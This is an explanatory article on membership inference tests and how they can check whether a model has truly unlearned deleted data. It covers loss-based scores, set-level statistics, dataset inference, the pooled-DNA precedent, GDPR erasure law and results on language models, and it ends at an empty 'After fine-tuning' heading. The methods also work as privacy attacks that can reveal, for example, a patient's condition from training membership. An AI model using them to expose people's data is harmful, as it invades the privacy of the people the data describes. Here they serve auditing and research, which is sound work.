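# Testing groups of records instead of single records for membership, and what this means for checking that a model has forgotten data

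## What a membership test and a deletion request are

A membership test uses a trained model's behaviour on some data to judge whether that data was in the model's training set. Researchers usually call this membership inference, and much of their work treats it as an attack on privacy. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical example. If someone can establish that a patient's clinical records helped to train a model for a particular disease, they learn that the patient has the disease. A membership test can also help the patient. If the patient asks the hospital to remove those records from the model, and the hospital reports that it has, the test offers a way to check.

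A record, such as an image or a passage of a few hundred words, is a member if it was in the training set and a non-member otherwise.

### Why training leaves a trace

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, so as to reduce a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training data. A language model predicts text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). Its loss on a record of T tokens is usually

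loss = −(1/T) × the sum of log p over the T tokens,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39. At one half, the loss is 0.69.

A model's loss falls during training partly because the model learns patterns that carry over to any text, such as grammar, and partly because each update adjusts its parameters to better predict the exact wording of the training records. Unseen records benefit only from the general patterns. Members therefore tend to have a somewhat lower loss than similar non-members, and membership tests rely on that gap.

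The gap can be tiny or absent for any one record. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, point out that a model may fail to memorise a given record at all, because its capacity is limited and the data is sampled and ordered at random during training. Some records are also harder to predict than others. Almost any language model can easily predict a standard software licence, while a poem in dialect may stay hard to predict even after a model has trained on it.

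Testers compute a score for each record, a single number that should differ between members and non-members. The simplest score is the loss itself. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, work with fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on a smaller collection. They divide a record's loss under the fine-tuned model by its loss under the original model, so that a record the original model already predicted well is not mistaken for a member.

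### From a score to a verdict

Suppose a tester knows the true status of fifteen records and measures these losses:

| Records | Losses |
|---|---|
| 5 members | 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 2.8, 3.1 |
| 10 non-members | 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2, 3.3, 3.5 |

The tester picks a threshold and labels a record a member if its loss is below it. For example, a threshold of 2.25 correctly flags two of the five members and wrongly flags one of the ten non-members. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the test flags, here 10%. Power is the share of members that it flags at that false-positive rate, here 40%. A looser threshold of 2.55 raises power to 60% and the false-positive rate to 30%. No threshold gives both high power and a low false-positive rate, because the two rows overlap so much.

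The AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores as more member-like than a randomly chosen non-member. The member has the lower loss in 34 of the table's 50 member/non-member pairs, so the AUC is 0.68. Guessing would give 0.5. The separation, written d, measures the same overlap as the difference between the two rows' average losses, in standard deviations. The averages are 2.52 and 2.80, and the standard deviation within each row is about 0.45, so d is about 0.6.

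A real tester does not know which of the suspect records are members, but may have comparison records that the model has not seen, whose scores show what a non-member should look like. The tester can use these to compute a p-value, which is the chance that a non-member would look at least as member-like as the suspect. For example, the ten non-members above can serve as comparison records for a suspect with a loss of 2.2. One of the ten has a loss that low. The usual cautious formula counts the suspect as well, which gives 2/11, or 0.18. A suspect with a lower loss than all ten would get 1/11, or about 0.09, which is the smallest p-value this method can produce with ten comparison records. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the suspect is a non-member.

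That probability depends on how common members are among the records under test, which Gulati and Wunder stress for audits where the deleted records are rare. With ten members and 1,000 non-members, a test with 40% power and a 10% false-positive rate would flag about four members and 100 non-members. Only about 4% of its flags would be right, though its AUC would still be 0.68.

### Unlearning

Deleting a file from a database doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Unlearning means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on the data. The records covered by a deletion request are called the forget set, and the remaining training records are called the retain set.

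The simplest way to delete a record is exact retraining, which means training the model again from the start on the retain set alone. Chen and colleagues call this the most legitimate method, and it is the usual standard for a correct deletion, but it takes a lot of computation. SISA reduces the computation by splitting the training data into separate parts, training a sub-model on each and combining their predictions. When a request arrives, the developer retrains only the sub-model whose part held the record. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, class such shortcuts as exact unlearning because the developer still retrains without the deleted data.

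Approximate unlearning changes the model's parameters directly instead of retraining it. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses the training step on the forget set to raise the model's loss on that data, while ordinary training on the retain set limits the damage elsewhere. This takes far less computation than retraining, but it may leave some of the forget set's influence in the model. The company then has to verify the result, and Graßhoff and colleagues found no standard way to do this.

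Membership tests can partly check whether a deletion worked. After a correct deletion, the forget set consists of non-members, so its scores should look like those of unseen records. Evaluators commonly compute the AUC between the two groups and take a value near 0.5 as a sign of forgetting. A value far below 0.5 is no better than one far above it, because a test can still distinguish the supposedly forgotten records by how much less familiar they look than unseen ones.

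### The legal basis for erasure

Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data, and Article 17 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives the same right. The right applies only on certain grounds, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. They include unlawful processing, data that the organisation no longer needs for its original purpose, and withdrawn consent where no other legal basis exists.

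Whether the right applies to trained models is a newer question. The CNIL, the French regulator, says in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) that the right covers training datasets and any model that is not anonymous, which generally includes large language models. The CNIL ranks retraining as the most effective remedy, but where retraining would be disproportionate, it accepts output filters, which block certain answers without changing the model's parameters. In one of its examples, a public figure who asks to be removed from a large language model can in principle expect a refusal, because retraining costs so much. In another, an insurance customer whose claim settlement appears in a model's answers can expect the company to propose a solution.

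Not everyone accepts cost as a reason not to retrain a model. Graßhoff and colleagues contrast the CNIL's position with that of Juliussen and colleagues, who argue that people have a legal basis under Article 17 to request full retraining, since only retraining comes with a proven guarantee. *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, summarises a similar split in replies to a British consultation. Developers mostly called retraining for erasure impractical, while civil society groups wanted non-compliant models retrained.

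The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, has not ruled out approximate methods. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, address sensitive data, such as health information, that developers collect unintentionally. The board writes that unlearning algorithms may become an alternative to filters or retraining if they "can guarantee deletion of specific data from a model". A guarantee is a high standard, and a membership test gives only an error rate. Gulati and Wunder also observe that Article 17 does not define how anyone should test a model for what remains of a record.

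Courts have mostly considered whether a model still contains something, whereas a membership test checks whether the developer trained on it. In a case that GEMA, the German music rights society, brought against OpenAI, both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the song lyrics for training. They disputed whether that amounted to copying, according to the law firm Bird & Bird in *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The court accepted that training data can become embedded in a model's parameters and remain retrievable. Courts disagree on this, and Hacker (2026) contrasts the Munich ruling with the one in *Getty Images v Stability AI* on whether a trained model reproduces the works it was trained on. A positive membership test would not settle such a case, because a record can be a member without being retrievable.

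### Why requests cover groups of records

The right to erasure belongs to a person, and one person usually has many records. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), several technology companies had planned to train models on data from private message services but have now committed not to. If they had gone ahead, a single user's request could have covered years of email. A participant who withdraws consent and leaves a medical study also has many records, such as scans, test results and notes from every visit.

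A book becomes a group of records because developers and testers cut long texts into pieces. Gulati and Wunder cap each scored record at 512 tokens. At that length, a 100,000-word novel makes about 250 records, and an author's request covering ten such novels would involve about 2,500.

Owners of collections also take action over everything they manage at once. GEMA has sued both OpenAI and the AI music company Suno, and Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that it won the Suno case too. These are copyright claims, not Article 17 claims, but a publisher whose licence to a developer has expired would give an auditor the same technical problem of checking whether a model still reflects a long list of works.

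Even small deletion requests end up in groups, because developers have good reason to batch them. The CNIL expressly allows a company to retrain periodically and handle several requests together. The law gives the company one month to respond, with a possible extension of two more, and the company can use filters until the next training run. Unlike the books in an author's backlist, the records in such a batch belong to different people, so none of them can learn about their own data from a verdict on the whole batch.

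### Four questions about a set

People who ask whether a developer "used the data" may mean any of four things. Suppose an author submits 200 passages and the developer trained on 60 of them.

- Did the developer train on this passage? There are 200 separate answers, and 60 of them are yes.
- Did the developer train on any of the passages? Yes.
- Did the developer train on all of them? No.
- On what fraction did the developer train? 30%.

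Someone negotiating a licence fee might care most about what fraction of the passages the model reflects, but someone who has asked for erasure needs it not to reflect *any* of them once the deletion is done. Learning that the model no longer reflects *all* of them is no use to that person, since removing a single passage would make that true.

A set test gives one verdict for a whole group of records. The best-known version, dataset inference, compares the scores of the suspect records with those of similar records known to be unseen. A set test usually assumes that the developer used none of the suspect records, and rejects that assumption if their average score is too member-like. Rejection is evidence that the developer used some of the records, but it doesn't establish that the developer used all of them or, on its own, show what fraction was used. For example, if the developer used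 60 of the author's 200 passages and each used passage's score shifted by 0.6 standard deviations, the average over all 200 would shift by 0.18. The average would be the same if the developer had used all 200 and each score had shifted by only 0.18.

Each question must also specify a stage of training. A passage may be absent from the fine-tuning data but present in the much larger collection used to train the original model. A request to the company that did the fine-tuning may concern only that stage.

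Researchers hold three main views on how an auditor should answer these questions. Some say the auditor should test the set as a whole, because the request covers a set and weak signals from many records add up. Others say the auditor should test every record separately, because a reassuring average can hide a few records that the model still plainly reflects. Gulati and Wunder defend a third view, that the auditor must first show that the comparison works correctly on a model retrained without the forget set, because until then a score near chance is no evidence of forgetting.

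## The case for testing sets: how weak signals add up

Auditors who test a whole set rely on averaging. Training on a record shifts its score slightly, but scores vary much more than that from record to record, mostly because some records are harder to predict than others. Averaging many scores reduces this variation without reducing the shift, so a shift far too small to see in one record can be clear in a thousand. Early tests on collections often scored records one at a time and then combined the scores. According to *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025), this has proved more effective than judging individual records.

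### How the evidence grows

A higher score means that a record looks more like a member. We scale the scores so that non-members' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Members' scores then average d, the separation between the two groups. We assume that members' scores also have a standard deviation of 1, and that both groups' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

With a single record, the auditor says "member" if the score exceeds a threshold z. Setting z = 1.645 gives a false-positive rate of 5%, because 5% of a standard bell curve lies above 1.645. Members' scores follow the same curve moved up by d, so a member's score exceeds the threshold with probability Φ(d − z), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

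Now suppose that the auditor has k records, and that either all of them are members or none are. The average of k independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√k, while the gap between a group of members and a group of non-members is still d. Multiplying the average by √k brings its standard deviation back to 1 and stretches the gap to √k·d. In other words, k records work like one record with √k times the separation:

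power = Φ(√k·d − z)

The same formula gives the number of records an auditor needs. To get a false-positive rate of α and miss a used set with probability β, √k·d has to equal z_α + z_β. Here z_α is the point that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability α, and z_β is the same for β. So

k = ((z_α + z_β) / d)²

Because of the square, an auditor whose separation halves needs four times as many records.

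Real scores rarely follow a bell curve exactly. This matters less for a group than for one record, because the average of many independent scores comes close to a bell curve even when the scores do not. The approximation is worst far into the tails, so the formula is less reliable for an auditor who wants an extremely low false-positive rate.

### A worked example

A test with an AUC of 0.52 is barely better than guessing. If the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions of equal width, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between their means in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.52 then corresponds to a d of about 0.071. Real tests can be this weak. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used a language model's plain loss to distinguish documents it had seen once from unseen documents of similar difficulty, and got an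 AUC of 0.519.

The formula gives the following power at a false-positive rate of 5%. The last column is for an auditor who has to estimate the non-member average.

| Records tested | Power if the non-member average is known | Power if it comes from an equal number of comparison records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 100 | 17% | 13% |
| 250 | 30% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 48% |
| 2,500 | 97% | 81% |

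On one record, the test is barely better than ignoring the model and flagging 5% of records at random, which would have a power of 5%. Even with a known non-member average, an author with one novel (about 250 records) would probably learn nothing from this test. An author with ten books would almost certainly detect their use if the developer had used them all.

A false-positive rate of 5% is high for an accusation. Lowering it to 1% with 95% power takes about 3,100 records at an AUC of 0.52 and about 12,500 at an AUC of 0.51.

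Improving the score therefore often helps more than collecting more records. At an AUC of 0.52, the formula gives about 1,200 records for a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 pairs of documents for the same result because they could compare the model with a nearly identical one that had not seen the documents. This comparison, which few auditors can make, raised the separation within pairs to 0.71.

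The last column of the table is lower because the comparison average has random error too. With k suspect records and r comparison records, the difference between the two averages has a variance of 1/k + 1/r. The test therefore has the same power as one with kr/(k + r) suspect records and a known non-member average. For two groups of 1,000, that is 500 records. To match the power in the middle column, the auditor would have to double both groups.

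The smaller group limits the test's power. A test with 1,000 suspect records and 100 comparison records has a power of about 17%, and adding a million more suspect records would hardly change that. Using 10,000 comparison records, ten for each of the 1,000 suspect records, would bring the power back up to about 69%.

### Why adding the scores is the best test

Instead of averaging the scores, an auditor could judge each record separately at a 5% false-positive rate and count the flags. The auditor would expect 50 flags among 1,000 unused records and about 58 among 1,000 used ones. The count varies by about seven from one set to the next, so this test has a power of only about 31%, compared with 73% for averaging. Counting is weaker because it ignores how far each score was from the threshold.

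The best method starts from the likelihood ratio, which is how probable a score is for a member divided by how probable it is for a non-member. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test has more power at a given false-positive rate than one that puts a threshold on this ratio, provided that each of the two hypotheses fully specifies the probabilities.

If the records are independent, the probability of seeing all their scores together is the product of the separate probabilities. If the developer also used either all of the records or none, there are only two hypotheses to compare, and the likelihood ratio for the set is the product of the records' ratios. The best test for the set therefore adds up the logarithms of the records' ratios.

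For bell curves of equal width, a record with score s has a log-likelihood ratio of d·s − d²/2. Over k records, these ratios add up to d times the total score, minus a constant. Ranking sets by that sum is the same as ranking them by their average score, so the plain average is the best test in the worked example.

Each record contributes little. With d at 0.071, a score one standard deviation above the non-member average is only about 1.07 times as likely to come from a member as from a non-member. But the logarithms of these ratios add up across records. In a typical set of 1,000 records that the developer used, they sum to about 2.5, which makes the scores as a whole about 12 times as likely if the developer used the set as if it did not. With 2,500 records, they are about 540 times as likely.

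The plain average is not the best test when some records carry more signal than others. Suppose that training shifts the scores of half of 1,000 records by 0.1 standard deviations and doesn't change the rest, perhaps because they are standard licence texts that the model could already predict. Averaging all 1,000 scores gives a power of about 47%, while an auditor who knows in advance which half to ignore gets about 72%.

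*A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) traces this treatment of membership to *Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool* (Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues). The lemma gives the best possible attack if the tester knows the population exactly and the data holder publishes an exact average. Gaucher and colleagues add that real cases are rarely so simple. With a neural network, the tester has to estimate both curves, which Carlini and colleagues did in 2022 by assuming that the scores were normally distributed.

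### The precedent in pooled DNA

Sankararaman and colleagues were studying genetics, where researchers had just learned that many weak signals together can reveal a lot. Studies of disease often published only the share of participants' DNA that carried a given variant at each of several hundred thousand markers, which are places in the genome where people commonly differ. Geneticists had assumed that these pooled figures hid the individuals, because in a study of 1,000 people, one person changes each figure by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

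Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* that the assumption was wrong. At each marker, they measured how much closer a person's DNA was to the pool's figure than to the figure for a reference population of similar ancestry. They averaged these differences over all the markers and divided by the standard error, the same √k step as in the derivation.

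They then mixed real DNA samples to check the method. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, they correctly sorted everyone they tested into contributors and non-contributors, even when each person supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. Using 50,000 markers instead of about 500,000 separated the two groups equally well. Their false positives came in the two-person mixtures, where the test also flagged contributors' parents and children.

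Visscher and Hill (2009) showed in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* that a pool of N people requires N(z_α + z_β)² independent markers. This is the formula for k with a separation of 1/√N per marker. A test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power needs about six markers for every person in the pool.

Visscher and Hill's simulations also confirm that having to estimate the non-member average reduces the test's power. With 50,000 markers and a pool of 10,000 people, the power was 71% when they knew the population's true figures and 48% when they estimated those figures from a reference sample the same size as the pool. After the 2008 result, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, restricted access to pooled data.

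The DNA test combines many markers from one person to determine whether that person was in the study, while a set test combines many records and supports a conclusion only about the group. The closest thing to a marker in a language model is a token, since a record's loss is already an average over its tokens. A person who joined the study contributed at every marker, so all of that person's markers share the same membership status. An author's passages may not, because a developer may have used some and skipped the rest.

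### Three theorems about a simple model

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) applies this kind of aggregation to training records. The method is meant for a company that suspects a rival of stealing its model or data. The company knows which records it trained on, so it can test whether the rival's model behaves differently on those records than on similar unseen ones.

They first proved that this works in a model simple enough to analyse by hand. Each record has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two blocks of numbers. The first block determines the label. The second contains D numbers of pure noise, each with variance σ². A linear classifier multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the label from the sign of the total. The weights start at zero. Training goes through m records once, multiplying each record by its label and adding the result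 to the weights.

The weights for the noise block are therefore the sum of all the training records' noise, each multiplied by its record's label. This sum is the trace the test is meant to detect. The score is the margin, which is the classifier's total multiplied by the true label. It is larger when the classifier is more confidently right.

Theorem 1 shows that members' margins are higher than non-members' by Dσ² on average. The classifier's weights include the noise from its training records, so scoring one of those records multiplies its noise by itself. This product is a sum of D squares, which averages Dσ². An unseen record's noise is not in the weights, and its product with the training records' noise averages zero.

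Theorem 2 concerns a single record. The noise from the other training records averages out to zero, but it gives each margin a standard deviation of about √(mD)·σ². Dividing the shift by this standard deviation gives a separation of about √(D/m). As the training set grows, the shift stays the same but the standard deviation increases, so the chance of judging one record correctly falls towards 0.5.

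In **Theorem 3**, the company tests the whole set by comparing the average margin of all m training records with the average margin of m unseen records. This multiplies the separation by √(m/2), which gives √(D/2). With a threshold halfway between the two expected results, the chance of a correct verdict is Φ(√D/(2√2)), regardless of the size of the training set.

Maini and colleagues illustrate this with 50,000 training records and D = 900. The set test fails with a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. For a single record, they report a success rate of 0.526, but the formula in Theorem 2, Φ(√(D/2m)), gives 0.538. That formula gives the AUC, and the proof introduces it only as an upper limit on the success rate. A tester who judges one record with the best threshold is right with probability Φ(d/2), or 0.527, which nearly matches the reported rate. The error does not affect the argument.

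More importantly, m cancels only because the company tests every one of its training records. If it revealed just 50 of the 50,000 and compared them with 50 unseen records, with a separation of 0.134 per record, it would detect the theft only about one time in six at a 5% false-positive rate. It would need about 1,750 records for 95% power at a 1% false-positive rate, and that number would grow in proportion to the size of the training set.

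### Experiments on image classifiers

Real networks proved much easier to test than the linear model suggests. Maini and colleagues trained image classifiers on standard image datasets and measured how far each image lay from the classifier's decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Training tends to push this boundary away from the training images.

Blind Walk, one of their two ways of measuring that distance, needs only the labels that a model returns. The tester adds random noise to a picture, keeps moving in the same direction until the label changes, and records the distance. The tester does this thirty times for each picture, and a small network turns the distances into one score. The company has trained this network on its own model's known members and non-members. A t-test then compares the average scores of equal numbers of private and public pictures. Testing 100 pictures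 takes fewer than 30,000 queries.

The researchers simulated six kinds of theft. In some, the rival had the training data or a copy of the model. In others, it could only query the model and train on the answers. With just ten private pictures from CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Blind Walk gave a p-value of about 10⁻²⁷ for a copy that the rival had further trained on other data, and about 10⁻¹⁰ for a model with a different design that the rival had trained on the same pictures. Models that an honest developer trained on separate data gave p-values between about 0.5 and 1 across the main experiments.

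Ten pictures were not always enough. On CIFAR100, a similar collection with 100 classes, they gave p-values of about 0.1 for rivals that had only queried the original model. But in most of the scenarios, the company could get a p-value below 0.01 by revealing fewer than 50 pictures, and often only 20 to 40. The paper calls a p-value below 0.01 confidence above 99%, but this does not mean that the probability of theft is 99%.

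These results imply a much larger separation than in the worked example. To expect a p-value of 0.01 from 50 private pictures and 50 public ones, a tester needs a separation of about 0.47. The separation is often far smaller for language models, so 50 records of each kind will often be too few to reach that p-value.

The company also had a model that it knew had trained on the records, which it used to learn what a member looks like. Few people asking for deletion would have such a model. The company's test is also meant to catch indirect use, so it could flag a rival's model that trained only on the original model's answers and never on the private pictures. That result would be correct as a sign of stolen knowledge, but a false positive for whether the pictures were in the rival's training set.

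### What the argument assumes

The √k formula depends on three assumptions.

**The formula assumes that the records are independent.** If their scores tend to rise and fall together, the average varies more than the formula predicts, and extra records add less evidence. Even the linear model doesn't quite meet this condition, because every margin depends on the same weights. An exact calculation for the average margin of the training records gives about twice the variance that independence would. With D = 900 the set test still almost never fails, but the added variance would matter more in a weaker test. Visscher and Hill found a similar limit in genetics, where neighbouring markers tend to be correlated. They estimate that the human genome has only about 50,000 independent markers, however many a laboratory measures.

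**The records share one status.** If the developer used only 30% of them, as in the earlier example of the author's passages, a test with an AUC of 0.52 needs about 11 times as many records, or roughly 35,000 instead of 3,100. Adding the log-likelihood ratios is also no longer exactly the best test, because it assumes the developer used all of the records or none. The best test is only slightly better when each record's signal is weak. When the signal is strong, a few used records may stand out individually while barely changing the average.

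**The comparison records are valid.** They must score as the suspect records would have scored if the developer had not used them. Averaging reduces random error but not a systematic difference between the two groups, and the √k formula amplifies that difference just as it amplifies a real signal. Suppose an auditor takes the non-member average from a very large collection that is 0.071 standard deviations harder to predict than the suspect records. When testing 1,000 unused records, the auditor would then conclude "member" 73% of the time, the same rate as for records the developer had used.

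The DNA research gives an extreme example of a bad comparison. Visscher and Hill simulated the original 2008 test with a pool of 1,000 people and a reference sample of 100, and the test wrongly placed 99% of absent people in the pool. Because the reference sample was smaller, its figures differed more from the population's than the pool's did, so almost anyone looked closer to the pool. A corrected test on the same data had a false-positive rate of about 6%.

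## Results on language and image models tested one record and many records at a time

The number of records an auditor needs depends mainly on how well a single record's score separates members from non-members. On current language models that separation is usually small, but it varies with the kind of data and the stage of training. The first stage is pretraining, followed by post-training, the fine-tuning that teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

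### One record at a time

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 membership tests on OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers published all the training data. This let them check that their non-members were absent from the data. They threw out any candidate non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data, then picked members that matched the remaining texts in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. A classifier that saw only the texts could not tell the two groups apart.

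The best test, which is also one of the oldest and simplest, compares the model's loss on a text with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink that text. Its AUC averaged 0.68, but only 0.59 on pretraining data alone. If scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.68 gives a power of about 16% at a 5% false-positive rate, and 0.59 about 9%.

Results varied widely between kinds of data. For the eight tests that worked best overall, the average AUC was 0.50 on scientific papers and 0.88 on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. On the newer OLMo 3, the five leading tests scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on the same problems, so an auditor could judge many of them one by one. Repetition in the training data doesn't explain the difference. Each web page in the benchmark appeared about nine times and was still hard to detect, while problems from another maths collection appeared only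 once or twice and were easier to detect. As model size increased, the average AUC for the better tests rose from 0.61 at one billion parameters to 0.68 at 13 billion, but by only 0.01 more at 32 billion.

Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) found in *WildTrace* that post-training data was hard to detect, even though there is less of it than pretraining data. They post-trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 2.5 million examples, close to what a real developer would do, and held back 250 examples of each of four tasks at each stage as non-members. The best of their 13 tests had an average AUC of 0.558. That test averaged 0.66 for the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate written answers; 0.52 for the second, in which it learns which of two answers people prefer; and 0.50 for the last, in which it earns rewards for its own answers.

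Zhang and colleagues also varied the amount of training data while keeping the same members in it. One score's AUC fell from 0.927 with 20,000 training examples to 0.517 with a million. The linear model described earlier shows the same pattern, with one record's separation shrinking as the training set grows. Comparing the model with the original it was fine-tuned from helped, but the AUC still fell from 0.89 at 100,000 examples to 0.70 at a million. Strong results on small fine-tuned models are therefore a poor guide to what an auditor would see in a large commercial one.

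Most of these tests use scores that take little compute, so a test that uses more might do better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one of the strongest, the likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2022. The tester trains many reference models, some with a given record and some without it, and records the distribution of losses on that record for each group. The tester then checks which distribution better fits the loss of the model under test. Since each record has its own pair of distributions, a text no longer looks like a non-member just because it is hard to predict.

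They trained more than 4,000 models of up to one billion parameters on web text, and used 128 reference models for each attack. For models that went through their data once, as is common in pretraining, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. Going through the data ten times raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797 for one model.

The verdicts on individual records were also unstable. Half of the records in the experiment were members, but of the 1,000 that looked most like members, only 713 were. For many members, the chance of a correct verdict was close to one half, and retraining with the data in a different order could change the verdict. Few auditors could afford to train 128 reference models, so for ordinary web text these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what an auditor should expect. The models were small by current standards, though, and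 the results from *OLMo-Detect* show that some data is much easier to detect.

Even a score of 0.59 is useful for a set test. By the formula in the previous section, an auditor would need about 120 suspect records and as many comparison records for 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate. If the score is 0.50, as it was on the scientific papers, no number of records is enough to reach that power.

### Dataset inference on pretrained models

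*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) adapted the earlier set test for image classifiers to language models. In its running example, an author suspects that a developer trained a model on her published books, and she still has unpublished drafts. A neutral third party, such as a court's expert, runs the test in four steps.

1. The author hands over passages from the published books, which are the suspect records, and passages from the drafts, which are the comparison records. The third party splits each collection into two halves, A and B.
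2. The third party computes 52 scores for every passage. Some are versions of the loss. Others look only at the least predictable tokens, measure how much the loss changes after adding typos or swapping in synonyms, or compare the loss with that of a model that has not trained on general web text.
3. Using only the A halves, the third party fits a linear model, which gives each of the 52 scores a weight so that the weighted sum separates suspect passages from comparison passages as well as possible.
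4. The third party applies those weights to the B halves and runs a t-test on whether the two averages differ in the direction that training would produce.

The method combines weighted scores because no single score worked on every kind of text. For example, a score based on altered wording was important for general web pages but useless for another web collection, where the plain loss did better. Splitting each collection into halves guards against a false alarm. With 52 weights to adjust, a linear model can separate almost any two collections it was fitted to. If the developer never used the books, and the drafts are otherwise like them, that separation should disappear in the B halves.

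Maini and colleagues tried this on Pythia, a family of models trained on a public collection called the Pile. The Pile is made up of subsets such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code, each with a held-out part that the models never saw. They used 20 subsets and models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On the largest model, with 1,000 texts, the test gave a p-value below 0.1 for all 20 subsets, and some p-values were as low as 10⁻³⁰. For more than half of the subsets, about 100 texts were enough. Results were weaker for smaller models and for models trained on data from which duplicate texts had been removed.

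These counts exclude a further 1,000 examples that the researchers set aside to fit the linear model. An author with only 100 suitable passages therefore could not run the test in this form.

A threshold of 0.1 looks lenient, but the way the researchers combined their results makes it much stricter. They repeated the test with ten different random splits and combined the p-values as

combined p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀).

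The combined p-value is never smaller than the largest of the ten. It falls below 0.1 only if a typical split gives a p-value of about 0.01 or less, so the detections on the Pile are stronger evidence than the threshold suggests.

The same rule makes the check for false positives less informative. The researchers compared two unseen halves of each held-out part, 500 texts against 500, and never got a combined p-value below 0.1. An ordinary test at that threshold would wrongly flag about two of 20 unused collections. Under this rule, even ten p-values of 0.07 combine to 0.52, so 20 clean results were likely as long as the halves were alike. They were alike because both came from the same held-out part. But an author's drafts may differ from the finished books in ways unrelated to training, and the linear model is fitted to detect such differences.

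Maini and colleagues showed that some earlier successes on single records came from comparing old Wikipedia articles with newer ones. Ren, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing each text with a paraphrase of itself. They paraphrase the second half of a text and measure how much the model's loss on that half rises. The loss should rise more if the model was trained on the original wording.

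### From a sentence to 500 documents

An auditor can't infer from a low p-value for one collection how often the test would be right about others. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, measured this by building many collections of documents from the Pile, some of members and some of non-members, and computing an AUC over whole collections. They also computed AUCs for sentences, paragraphs (pieces short enough for the model to read at once) and single documents.

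Their method simplifies the one in *LLM Dataset Inference*, using ten scores instead of 52. They fitted the linear model on 1,000 texts they knew to be members and 1,000 they knew to be non-members, an advantage few auditors have. On sentences from scientific papers, Wikipedia and the Hacker News forum, the method did no better than guessing. The table gives the AUC for larger units on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. All of these results concern pretraining.

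| Source | One paragraph | One document | 500 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 0.557 | 0.697 | 0.943 |
| Wikipedia | 0.553 | 0.560 | 0.850 |
| Hacker News | 0.514 | 0.513 | 0.709 |
| Court opinions (FreeLaw) | 0.526 | 0.538 | 0.551 |
| Computer code (GitHub) | 0.494 | 0.491 | 0.497 |

Membership tests on single documents work much better for papers than for Wikipedia articles because papers are longer. A paper averages about 14,000 tokens, which gives the test several paragraphs to combine, while an average Wikipedia article fits into one. Five hundred papers contain about seven million tokens, as much text as some 55 novels, while five hundred Wikipedia articles contain about as much as three. Even for papers, tests on collections of a few dozen barely beat guessing.

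Puerto and colleagues conclude that combining scores starts to work once the AUC for a paragraph passes about 0.51. When the paragraph AUC was 0.51, the AUC for collections was between 0.5 and 0.65, and when it was 0.53, between 0.6 and 0.9. But passing this level was not enough for the court opinions, where the AUC was 0.526 for paragraphs and only 0.551 for 500 documents together.

The Hacker News average of 0.709 is also not very reliable. The standard deviation across five runs was 0.34, so at least one run must have scored below 0.5. The collections overlap because the Pile has too few unseen documents to fill hundreds of separate ones. If the unseen documents in one run are slightly easier to predict than the members, nearly every collection in that run has the same error. The result for scientific papers is much more reliable, with a standard deviation of only 0.025.

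The results on code and court opinions are hard to reconcile with *LLM Dataset Inference*, which reports success on every subset. The larger model and the 42 extra scores may explain the difference. Or the linear model may sometimes have picked up a difference between the used and unused texts that was unrelated to training. Ren and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of error by comparing unseen web pages with unseen news articles, and the test wrongly classified the web pages as members.

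### After fine-tuning

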